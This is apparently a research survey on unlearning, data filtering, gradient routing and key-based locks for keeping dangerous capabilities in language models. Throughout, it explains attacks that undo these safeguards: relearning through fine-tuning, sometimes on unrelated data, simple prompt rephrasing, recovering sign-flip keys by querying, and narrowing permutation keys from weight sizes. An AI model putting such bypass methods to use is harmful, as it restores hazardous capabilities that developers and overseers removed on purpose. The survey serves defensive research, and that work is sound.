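Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise version of this distinction. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the final weights should look no different, apart from chance, from those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards and $Y$ the correct answer. Removal then requires

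$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate whether unlearned information is still in a real model's weights, so researchers test for it by relearning, which means fine-tuning the model to see how easily the knowledge returns. If they train the model on the same answers they test, correct answers are ambiguous because the training may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by dividing a set of unrelated facts into two groups. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on the first and test it only on the second. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, so correct answers about the second group must have come from information that was still in the weights.

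### One method step by step

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that researchers most often use as a baseline in these tests. It needs a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other texts. The software then does the following:

1. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks a fixed vector $u$ that points in a random direction.
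2. It runs forget texts through the model and measures how far the activations at a chosen layer are from $u$.
3. It runs retain texts through both the model and the frozen copy and measures how far apart their activations are.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce both distances, and repeats.

In symbols, with $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations of the changing model on text $x$ and $h_0(x)$ for those of the frozen copy, the software minimises

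$$\underbrace{\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - u \rVert^2}_{\text{scramble}} + \alpha \underbrace{\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2}_{\text{preserve}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. When the model is asked about virology, its later layers now receive something close to noise, so it answers badly. But the objective only measures activations, so training can satisfy it by disrupting the use of the facts without erasing them from the weights.

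### What relearning recovers

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget texts badly and the retain texts well, and the third method trains it on wrong answers. For each subject, they used five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The subjects included the years of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge.

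Retraining brought the models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method when the model had learned the facts in its original training and the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the event years.

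Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but most of it after RMU. Tests that use freshly taught facts can therefore make an unlearning method look stronger than it is. The retraining test also applies only to facts, because skills such as programming are hard to divide into two groups where practising one doesn't help with the other.

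For a lock, this means that an attacker who knows some of the erased facts can use them to recover others. The attacker may not even need data on the erased subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and a method called LLMU, and found that training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely. The experiments on password-locked models didn't settle whether unrelated data could undo a lock, but it did undo the unlearning in these models, so a provider who screens fine-tuning data for dangerous content wouldn't notice the attack. Doshi and Stickland also found that adding five worked examples to the prompt or rephrasing the question in simple ways raised accuracy on some unlearning tests more than tenfold.

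### Copying a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning fails only because methods like RMU imitate ignorance badly. They trained one model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on only the English tokens. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

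When both models were fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never learned Korean and still contain much of what it learned. Testing only the models' answers would not have revealed this difference.

The outcome changed when Lee and colleagues trained a network with fresh random weights to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation. This student learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The students kept the wanted skills and resisted relearning far better than their teachers, sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation transfers the teacher's behavior but not the leftover knowledge in its weights.

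Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They mix its weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network survives and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. More damage removes more of the unwanted capability but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small models and clean tasks, such as erasing multiplication while keeping addition. A developer could use the method to produce the public half of a lock from a model that has already learned a dangerous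 capability, then fine-tune an adapter to restore it for keyholders.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering removes documents about a subject before training begins, so there is much less to unlearn later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stronger version of the filter removed any document with at least two such terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the weaker version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents meant for the last stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed.

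O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The filtered models resisted throughout this training, which was more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking, the method other researchers had used to strengthen password locks, failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

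Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts in the prompt.

This weakness suggests a different kind of removable part, a database kept outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider could give trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. If the weights are published, the developer could encrypt the database so that only someone with the key could read it. This would work better for knowledge that exists as text than for skills that a model acquires through long practice.

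### How much filtering gains

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about farming may contain a paragraph on disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, performance matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

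They also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to do this after token removal as after RMU. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* suggests.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the removed documents as well. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step on removed medical documents in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting them. They compared the number of tokens an attacker would need to bring each model of about one billion weights to the unfiltered model's level on medical papers:

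| Training | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had learned little medicine, so the RMU row doesn't show how well unlearning works on a model that has learned it. The suppressed model performed almost as well as the unfiltered one on general text, though it lost some knowledge of biology.

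A suppressed model more than meets the definition of inertness, since teaching it medicine takes 20 times as much training as teaching a model that never saw the filtered documents. But that training is only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and an attacker can always start from a less resistant public model. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. The method could also make it harder for keyholders to restore the skill, because their adapter would have to overcome the same resistance, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test this.

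### Giving a capability its own weights

Filtering produces a good public model but leaves the developer without the capability that the key should unlock. The developer can train an adapter on the removed material afterwards, or assign the capability to particular weights during the original training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the second approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks or reduces some of these changes, depending on what the example is about, so that what the model learns about one subject is stored in a chosen group of weights. Deleting those weights afterwards removes what the model learned there.

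Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, in work that came largely out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They reserve a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject and divide the training data into three groups:

- When an example is clearly about the subject, the whole model reads it but only the reserved weights change.
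- When an example is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- When the software can't tell, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. A lock would encrypt and keep them instead.

This method has an advantage over filtering for the third group. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the filter to keep more useful text would also let more dangerous text through. With gradient masking, examples that the classifier missed still tend to change the reserved weights, because those are the weights that already respond to the subject. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the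 training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

Their largest test used a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. After deletion, relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for RMU and between 85 and 92 million for two strengths of filtering. However, the model learned general knowledge about 5% less efficiently. These token counts are tens to hundreds of times larger than those in *DETER*, but the two studies used different subjects, targets and training settings, so the counts can be meaningfully compared only within each study.

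Shilov and colleagues point out that a single training run gives the developer two models, one before deletion and one after. They leave most of the work on the pre-deletion model to later research.

### Removable modules at larger scale

Roland and colleagues studied the keyholder's side more fully. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject next to the main calculation in every layer. If $E_1$ is the main part and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the layer's output is

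$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. A virology paper always trains the virology module, and it trains the main part only some of the time. Blocking it from the main part entirely would separate the subject better, but the complete model would then be worse at virology.

The 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues score each model by how far through training an ordinary model is when it predicts the same text equally well. A score of 1 means the model has the full skill. On average, models with a module switched on scored about the same as models trained on suitably filtered data, both on the skills they kept and on the skills they lost.

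In an earlier test on children's stories, a model without the module for one story type scored 0.61 on that type, and a filtered model scored 0.65. Even these low scores are above zero because most of what helps a model predict such a story is ordinary English, which no lock should remove.

On most measures, GRAM did about as well as ordinary LoRA adapters trained on top of a base model that had never seen the sensitive data. This held for models of up to five billion weights. GRAM was better when several modules were on at once, while LoRA adapters interfered with each other. It was also better when half the training data had no labels, scoring 0.60 on material it should have lost, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. A developer with good labels and only one subject to lock may therefore do just as well with LoRA, which is simpler.

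The attack in these experiments was weak. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect more training to recover part of the skill, even from filtered models. They measured how well the models predict text, which is only a proxy for how well the models do a task. They also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into an assistant.

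*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses larger models for a different purpose. It describes training a frozen model with added adapters and routing unwanted behaviour into adapters that researchers can later delete. Deleting an adapter removes only what the new training added, so the original model keeps everything it had already learned.

| Method | Where the capability goes | Largest model tested |
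|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights in each layer | 254 million weights |
| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | Added modules | 5 billion |
| LoRA on a filtered base, Roland and colleagues | Added adapters | 5 billion |
| Routing into adapters, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* | Adapters on a frozen model | 8 billion in reinforcement learning, 32 billion in fine-tuning |
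| Gated expert modules, Wybitul | Modules that the model switches on itself | None |

Wybitul's proposal uses the same kind of module to trigger a credential check. The model would learn to switch on its virology module whenever it needed virology, and software outside the model would detect this and check the user's credentials. Because the detector is part of the model, a clever prompt couldn't exploit the gap between the model and a weaker monitor. But the check runs on the provider's server, so someone with the weights could run the module without it. If the module were encrypted, they would also need the key.

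### Modules for other purposes

Some modular systems control access to data instead of dangerous skills. AdapterSwap trains a separate adapter on each group of documents and gives each user only the adapters for documents that user is allowed to see. FlexOlmo lets organisations train expert modules on their own private data and later leave a module out of the shared model. Neither was designed to stop a determined attacker from relearning a capability, but both show why developers want parts they can add and remove.

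Locket uses adapters to add refusals to a model that already has the capability, rather than to add the capability itself. Authorised users get the model without the relevant adapter. This suits a provider that sells different features to different customers on its own servers. If the weights were public, anyone could run the model without the adapter, and encrypting the adapter would protect only the refusals, not the capability.

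### Why not encrypt a second model?

Separating capabilities within a model may seem unnecessary, because a developer could publish a filtered model openly and a complete one in encrypted form, as with versions A and B in the earlier example.

The main reply is that separate models take more computing and storage. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of a model, one general and four with an extra subject each. Training them separately took five times as much computing as one run and produced five times as many weights to store. GRAM produced all five from one run. At 800 million weights per model, the separate versions hold four billion weights in total, while a general model with four modules holds about one billion. The modules can also be combined, so four of them give 16 sets of capabilities, which would otherwise require 16 separate models.

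The developer can avoid most of the extra training by copying the filtered model and fine-tuning all of the copy's weights on the sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues tried this and got results similar to GRAM's with the same amount of training. The remaining costs are for storage and serving. A provider with many customers would rather keep one large model in memory and add small modules than keep five large models in memory, especially if some of the five have few users.

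This matters less for published weights. A laboratory with the key would download the complete model and run only that one, so it would need about as much memory as before. With one subject to lock, the developer would have to store and distribute one extra file the size of the model. That is a small burden, and it avoids the risk that a small module can't hold the whole skill. LoRA adapters in particular may be too small for a subject with a lot of training data, and Roland and colleagues' test used only 1% as much sensitive text as general text. Modules become more attractive as the number of subjects grows and different users need different combinations.

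## Keys that change the weights

An encrypted module reveals nothing without its key because every number in it is scrambled. Other locks leave almost all of a network's weights readable but disable some or all of its abilities. The key restores them by flipping the signs of weights, filling in missing weights or moving weights to other positions. Because the key never enters the prompt, nobody can unlock the model by typing something close to it.

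### Locks against piracy

Earlier locks of this kind protect intellectual property. A company that sells a network wants stolen copies to be useless, so these locks disable the whole model, including its harmless abilities.

In 2020, Chakraborty and two colleagues proposed hardware-protected neural networks, which keep the key in a tamper-proof chip. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, describe the design and attack it. Each protected neuron has its own key bit $K$, and before applying ReLU it computes

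$$z = (-1)^{K}\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b).$$

If $K$ is 1, the hardware flips the sign of the neuron's sum. The company trains the network with these flips in place, so the weights fit that key. According to Li and colleagues, the 2020 paper found that retraining the network from a random wrong key took more computing than training a new one. That result would meet the definition of inertness.

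Li and colleagues gave their attacker the weights and a working device to query, but no access to the key inside it. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, the device's answers near the point where a sum is zero can reveal whether the hardware flips that sum's sign. The attack worked through the network layer by layer and recovered the exact key in all 12 tests, with keys of 32 to 196 bits. It took at most 122,744 queries and two hours, although there are about $10^{59}$ possible 196-bit keys. As with Shamir's corner function, the attacker could find the secret piece by piece.

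Someone who has the weights but no working device can't use this attack. On the larger networks they wouldn't need it, because the model works almost as well with a wrong key. A ResNet image classifier with a 196-bit key scored 95.2% with the right key and an average of 94.9% with random wrong keys. A key of that length controls at most 196 neurons, and disabling a large network takes more than that if the neurons are chosen at random.

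*CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) ranks a network's weights by size or a similar measure of importance, sets the top 5% to zero and gives the missing values to authorised users as the key. Without the key, the accuracy of three image classifiers fell from about 94% to 10% on a collection with ten categories, which is no better than guessing. Removing a random 5% reduced accuracy far less. An owner can also remove fewer weights and offer the weakened network as a free version.

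When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the locked classifiers on 10% of the original training images, accuracy rose by 24 to 30 percentage points, to between 34% and 40%. They count this as resilience because it is far below the original 94%. To judge whether the locked weights are inert, one would compare it with the accuracy of a new network trained on that same 10% of the images. They also cite an estimate that cracking a multilayer network would take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker doesn't have to recover the missing values, since any weights that make the network work will do.

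Fine-tuning can also break such a lock by accident. When an owner adapts the locked network to a new task, the remaining weights may come to compensate for the missing ones. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted a network locked with CoreLocker to CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories. The network then scored 76% without the key, compared with 87% for authorised users. The owner would have to make a new key and distribute the whole network again.

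Their solution, AdaLoc, again uses the largest 5% of the weights as the key, but restricts all later training to those weights. The rest of the network never changes, so it remains useless without the key, and authorised users only need the new key values after an update. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it. This lets the owner update the model, but someone who has the weights and retrains the network can change the other 95% too. Wang and colleagues note that their "key" is not a cryptographic key.

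A company that wants to disable an entire model could simply encrypt it. The advantage of withholding a few weights instead is that only those need protected hardware, while the rest can stay in ordinary memory.

### One set of weights in two configurations

Tiered Language Models, which El Feghali and colleagues introduced in June 2026, lock only chosen capabilities. The developer publishes one complete set of weights, which anyone can run as an ordinary language model (the public configuration). A user with the key can rearrange about 5% of the weights to produce the keyed configuration, which has the additional capabilities.

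The key is a list of swaps. Some swaps exchange two attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Others exchange two hidden units, single neurons in the part of a layer that processes each word separately. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. The swaps change where weights are in the network but not their values.

The two units in a swap always come from different layers. Swapping two units within a layer would have no effect, because the layer adds up the contributions of its hidden units in any order. A unit moved to a different layer receives different inputs and sends its output to a different place.

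The published weights are $\theta$, and $C_K(\theta)$ is the same weights after the swaps in key $K$. El Feghali and colleagues choose the key at random before training. They use the term "tier parameters", written $S$, for the weights that the key moves. TrojanNet had earlier used permutations to hide a secret image network inside another network.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because its layers depend on the right units being in the right places. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train both configurations from the beginning.

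### Joint pretraining

In the first stage, the model learns from ordinary public text. The software runs each batch through both configurations and computes a gradient for each. It then uses them differently for the two groups of weights:

| Weights | Gradient from the public configuration | Gradient from the keyed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Tier parameters $S$, about 5% | Not used | Used in full |
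| All other weights | Half | Half |

If $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss on a batch in the public configuration, the updates follow

$$g_S = \nabla_S\, \ell(C_K(\theta)), \qquad g_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\text{rest}}\, \ell(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\text{rest}}\, \ell(C_K(\theta)).$$

The public configuration still uses the tier parameters when it processes text, but its training updates only the other weights, so it learns to depend less on the tier parameters. This matters in the second stage, when the developer changes those parameters to teach the model something private.

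Both configurations learn whatever the public text contains, so if that text includes advanced virology, the public configuration will learn it and no key will remove it. The method locks only what the second stage adds, so a developer would still have to filter the training data first, as with an encrypted adapter.

### Private fine-tuning

In the second stage, the developer freezes the other 95% of the weights and trains only the tier parameters on private data, always in the keyed configuration. Because the public configuration contains the same parameters in different places, this training could damage it. El Feghali and colleagues limit the damage with a second term in the loss:

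$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{private}}\bigl[\ell(C_K(\theta))\bigr]}_{\text{learn the private data}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{now}})\bigr]}_{\text{keep the public model as it was}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ contains the probabilities that the public configuration gave to each possible next word at the end of pretraining, and $p_{\text{now}}$ contains its current ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second set has moved from the first:

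$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

This measure is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If only two words are possible and their probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 45% and 55%, it is about 0.45. The factor $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, sets how much the measure counts. Lowering $\beta$ lets the keyed configuration learn the private data better but allows the public configuration to drift further.

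El Feghali and colleagues also tried replacing the KL term with further training on public text in both configurations. This saves memory because it doesn't require a frozen copy of the model. With one key, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better and the public one kept slightly less of its general ability. The replacement was less reliable with several keys.

The KL term is computed only on public text. The loss doesn't penalise the public configuration for learning the private material or make that material harder to relearn later. Any separation between the two configurations has to come from the different placement of the tier parameters, so experiments have to establish how complete it is.

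### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with 180 million weights on 18 billion tokens of English and a model with 650 million weights on 65 billion tokens. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities.

The first test was to fine-tune the larger model on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration became steadily better at predicting Spanish text and kept its ability in English, while the public configuration's performance did not change in either language. Given the Spanish words for "The capital of Spain is", the keyed configuration continued in Spanish with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid", while the public configuration produced fragments around the word "español". An experiment with Portuguese gave similar results.

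In the second test, the larger model was trained to follow instructions, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers. Within 500 training steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the configurations with each other. If so, 85% means that the keyed answers were usually better than those of an untuned model of the same size, which is a low standard.

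The third test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. In a typical text, Alice works as a doctor, is 42, enjoys swimming and earns $83,472. El Feghali and colleagues showed the smaller model the four statements about each person in all 24 possible orders, then gave it three of them and asked it to complete the fourth. The keyed configuration learned to answer perfectly, and the public configuration never got an answer right.

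The method also allows several levels of access. In another experiment, the smaller model had three keys, each for a different 5% of its weights. The first key unlocked German, adding the second unlocked Turkish, and adding the third unlocked Spanish. Teaching the model each new language left the earlier ones intact, and its public performance hardly changed.

### Training cost and key size

Running both configurations at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that running the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps reduces the extra computation to about 5%. The keyed configuration was then slightly worse at predicting public text, but private fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

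Sharing weights also slows training slightly, as the tiered model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on public text. After both learned Spanish, the keyed configuration did about as well as the ordinary model. In these small models, the method therefore nearly meets two of the three requirements for a lock, because keyholders get nearly the full capability and the public model is only slightly worse.

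The key itself is small, because it lists positions instead of weights. El Feghali and colleagues compare it with a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well and has 1% as many weights as the model:

| Model size | Adapter | Smallest possible key |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million weights | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB |

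The last two rows are calculations for models not trained in the paper. The actual key files are larger because they use a less compact format. Applying a key to a model with 30 billion weights would take about 41 milliseconds.

The comparison assumes that the developer sends the whole adapter to each authorised user through a secure channel. If the developer instead published the adapter in encrypted form, each user would need just a 128-bit (16-byte) key, nearly 400 times smaller than the key for the 180-million-weight model. The public download would grow by only 1%.

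El Feghali and colleagues also object that scientists can't study an adapter they can't read, whereas they can inspect every weight in a tiered model. An attacker can inspect those weights too, and lacks only their correct arrangement.

### Retraining on half the biographies

The robustness tests assume that the attacker has the weights and knows how the method works. In the first, El Feghali and colleagues divided the 400 invented people into two halves. They fine-tuned the public configuration on one half, without the key, and tested it on the other. They did this with three models:

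- an ordinary model that had never seen any of the biographies
- a tiered model before private fine-tuning
- a tiered model whose keyed configuration knew all 400 people

All three learned the first half within a few passes through the data, but none gave a single correct answer about the second half, even after 100 passes.

This result rules out the simplest kind of failure, in which the public configuration contains a gate like a trained password. Training it to answer questions about 200 people would probably have opened such a gate, and the model would have revealed the facts about the other 200 too. The third model's weights already contained the facts that the attacker was teaching, yet its public configuration learned them at about the same speed as a model that had never seen them. This is as expected if the facts were inert, although all three models learned so quickly that a small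 advantage would be hard to see.

Because the test counts an answer as correct only if every token matches, it could miss weaker traces, such as a public configuration that gives Alice's true salary a slightly higher probability than other salaries. The model also learned these facts in a brief fine-tuning run. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that a lock can look stronger when tested on such facts than it would be for knowledge acquired over a longer period.

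### Why the result may not carry over to skills

Alice's salary doesn't help anyone work out Bob's. As in Deeb and Roger's test, any correct answer about an unseen person is therefore a sign of a leak. But this independence also means that having half of the data doesn't help an attacker learn the other half.

Someone who learns half of a large collection of Spanish texts can read most of the other half, because the same words and grammar occur throughout. Programming and laboratory skills also build on a limited number of methods. An attacker who retrains a model on some Spanish will therefore always improve its Spanish in general, so what matters is how fast it improves. If starting from the locked weights shortens the training, the capability isn't inert.

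A suitable test would be to fine-tune the public configuration of the model with locked Spanish, the tiered model that never learned Spanish, and an ordinary English model, then count how many tokens each needs to reach a given level of performance. El Feghali and colleagues have already trained all three at the smaller size.

The retraining and partial-key tests used only the biographies. The appendices contain more experiments with Spanish, but the only attack among them was an attempt to find the tier parameters from the sizes of the weights. None of the three attacks targeted instruction-following.

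The missing test matters because Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even after it had almost stopped showing any sign of the language. The public configuration of a tiered model could likewise relearn Spanish quickly, because the units that learned it are still in the file. But those units are in the wrong layers, where they may or may not be usable in retraining.

Instruction-following would be a poor choice for such a test. The examples that El Feghali and colleagues used are public, and 500 steps of training on them produced most of the improvement. An attacker could cheaply teach the same behaviour to any comparable model, so locking it would deny them hardly any advantage.

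### Partial keys

The second attack assumes that part of the key has leaked. El Feghali and colleagues applied random selections of the correct swaps to the model that had memorized the biographies. They tested from 5% to 100% of the key, with 100 selections at each level. Accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply.

The paper says that the key "behaves more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control". The resemblance is limited because the model begins to reveal its locked capabilities to someone who is still missing some of the swaps, while a digital locker reveals nothing if even one bit of the key is wrong. The test also used random selections of swaps, with no attempt to work out the missing ones.

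### Weight magnitudes

The third attack looks for traces of the key in the published weights. Private fine-tuning changes only the tier parameters, and many of the units that the key moves end up with smaller weights than their neighbours. El Feghali and colleagues ranked the units in each layer by size and selected the smallest, assuming that the attacker knew how many the key moves. About 54% of the selected units were ones that the key moves in the biographies model, and 52% in the Spanish model. When they selected the largest hidden units instead, only about 3% were correct. In the model with three keys, even the best combined ranking found only about 41%.

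This attack doesn't reveal which unit belongs in which place. But knowing which units move does remove many possibilities. For $N$ units and $k$ swaps, the number of possible keys is

$$M(N, k) = \frac{N!}{(N - 2k)!\; 2^k\; k!}.$$

With 20 units and six swaps, there are about 1.3 billion keys. An attacker who knows which 12 units move has only 10,395 pairings to try. In a real model, there would still be far too many pairings to try one by one. El Feghali and colleagues suggest that adding a term to the loss could keep the two groups of units similar in size and so weaken the trace.

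### Many permutations don't prove security

The key for the smaller model takes at least 5.85 KiB to write down, or about 48,000 bits, so there are roughly $2^{48{,}000}$ possible keys. A standard cipher with a 128-bit key has only $2^{128}$. If attackers could only try complete keys, the tiered model would be far more secure than necessary.

But the number of keys measures security only if a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles. They guess a few letters, see whether words appear, and keep the guesses that help. Li and colleagues could likewise recover a 196-bit sign-flip key because their attack gave them information about individual bits.

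The partial-key test provides some evidence that a tiered model doesn't give such hints, since the model got no more questions about the biographies right with a mostly correct key than with a mostly wrong one. But an attacker can measure more than correct answers. Joint pretraining also trained the keyed configuration to handle ordinary English, so the model's loss on English text might fall gradually as more swaps become correct. Activations might also contain hints. El Feghali and colleagues didn't report whether any such measure changes smoothly, and an attacker needs only one that does.

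Cryptographers usually deal with this problem through a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. Lockable obfuscation and signature checks have such proofs, but no one has given one for a tiered model. Such a proof would be hard to find because the model's weights come from training on real text, while these proofs depend on exact descriptions of how random values enter a calculation.

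Even if the permutation were proven hard to find, someone with the weights could ignore it and retrain the public configuration. An encrypted adapter avoids some of this uncertainty, whereas the tier parameters contain, in readable form, information learned from the private data.

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that a well-equipped attacker could try methods beyond their three attacks, including structured searches for the permutation, analysis of activations, and attacks that combine the traces in the weights with knowledge of the task. They also warn that larger models may leak in new ways, and that they tested only one choice of units to swap. They couldn't directly test a capability such as advanced virology because models of this size don't have it.

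## Why learned capabilities are harder to lock than programs

Encrypting the `takeover` subroutine in the network engineers' program takes a few lines of code and stops it from running. Nobody has yet shown how to do the same to a dangerous skill that a large language model has learned. One explanation has to do with the capability itself, and another with the trigger that unlocks it.

### The capability behind the lock

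The argument about the capability has three premises:

1. Cryptography protects only what is missing from the released weights until the key supplies it.
2. Training builds a dangerous capability largely out of general skills that the public model must keep.
3. Those general skills let a weight-holder rebuild the capability cheaply.

If all three are true, a lock costs an attacker no more than rebuilding does. Let $b$ be the cost of breaking the key and $r$ the cost of rebuilding the capability from the public part of the model. The attacker takes the cheaper route, so

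$$c_A(M_L) \le \min(b, r).$$

A random 128-bit key makes $b$ astronomically large, which leaves $r$ as the limit.

A lock can be perfectly inert and still give little protection against an attacker. A comparable model that never learned the capability has the same general skills, so teaching it the capability also takes about $r$.

The premise about missing material holds for the methods that work today. A gate leaves the capability in the file, while a digital locker makes it unreadable. But cryptography can sometimes protect material that is present. For instance, in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, only a keyholder can find pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Obfuscation could in principle hide a whole capability in a similar way, so the premise depends on obfuscation remaining impractical.

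### Secret facts and the skill of finding flaws

Suppose a company trains an adapter on 400 access codes of ten random digits each, then encrypts the adapter. Even with the best language model in the world, an attacker would face ten billion possibilities for each code, and knowing 399 of the codes would not help them guess the last one. The lock protects the whole list because nothing in the rest of the model, including its general skills, helps to rebuild it.

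Finding software flaws takes abilities that ordinary programming also requires. For example, a program might copy a user's message into a space reserved for 64 characters without checking the message's length. To spot the flaw, a model has to read the code, follow the message from one function to the next and notice that nothing limits its length. A programming assistant needs the same abilities to write the copying step correctly or to explain why the program crashes.

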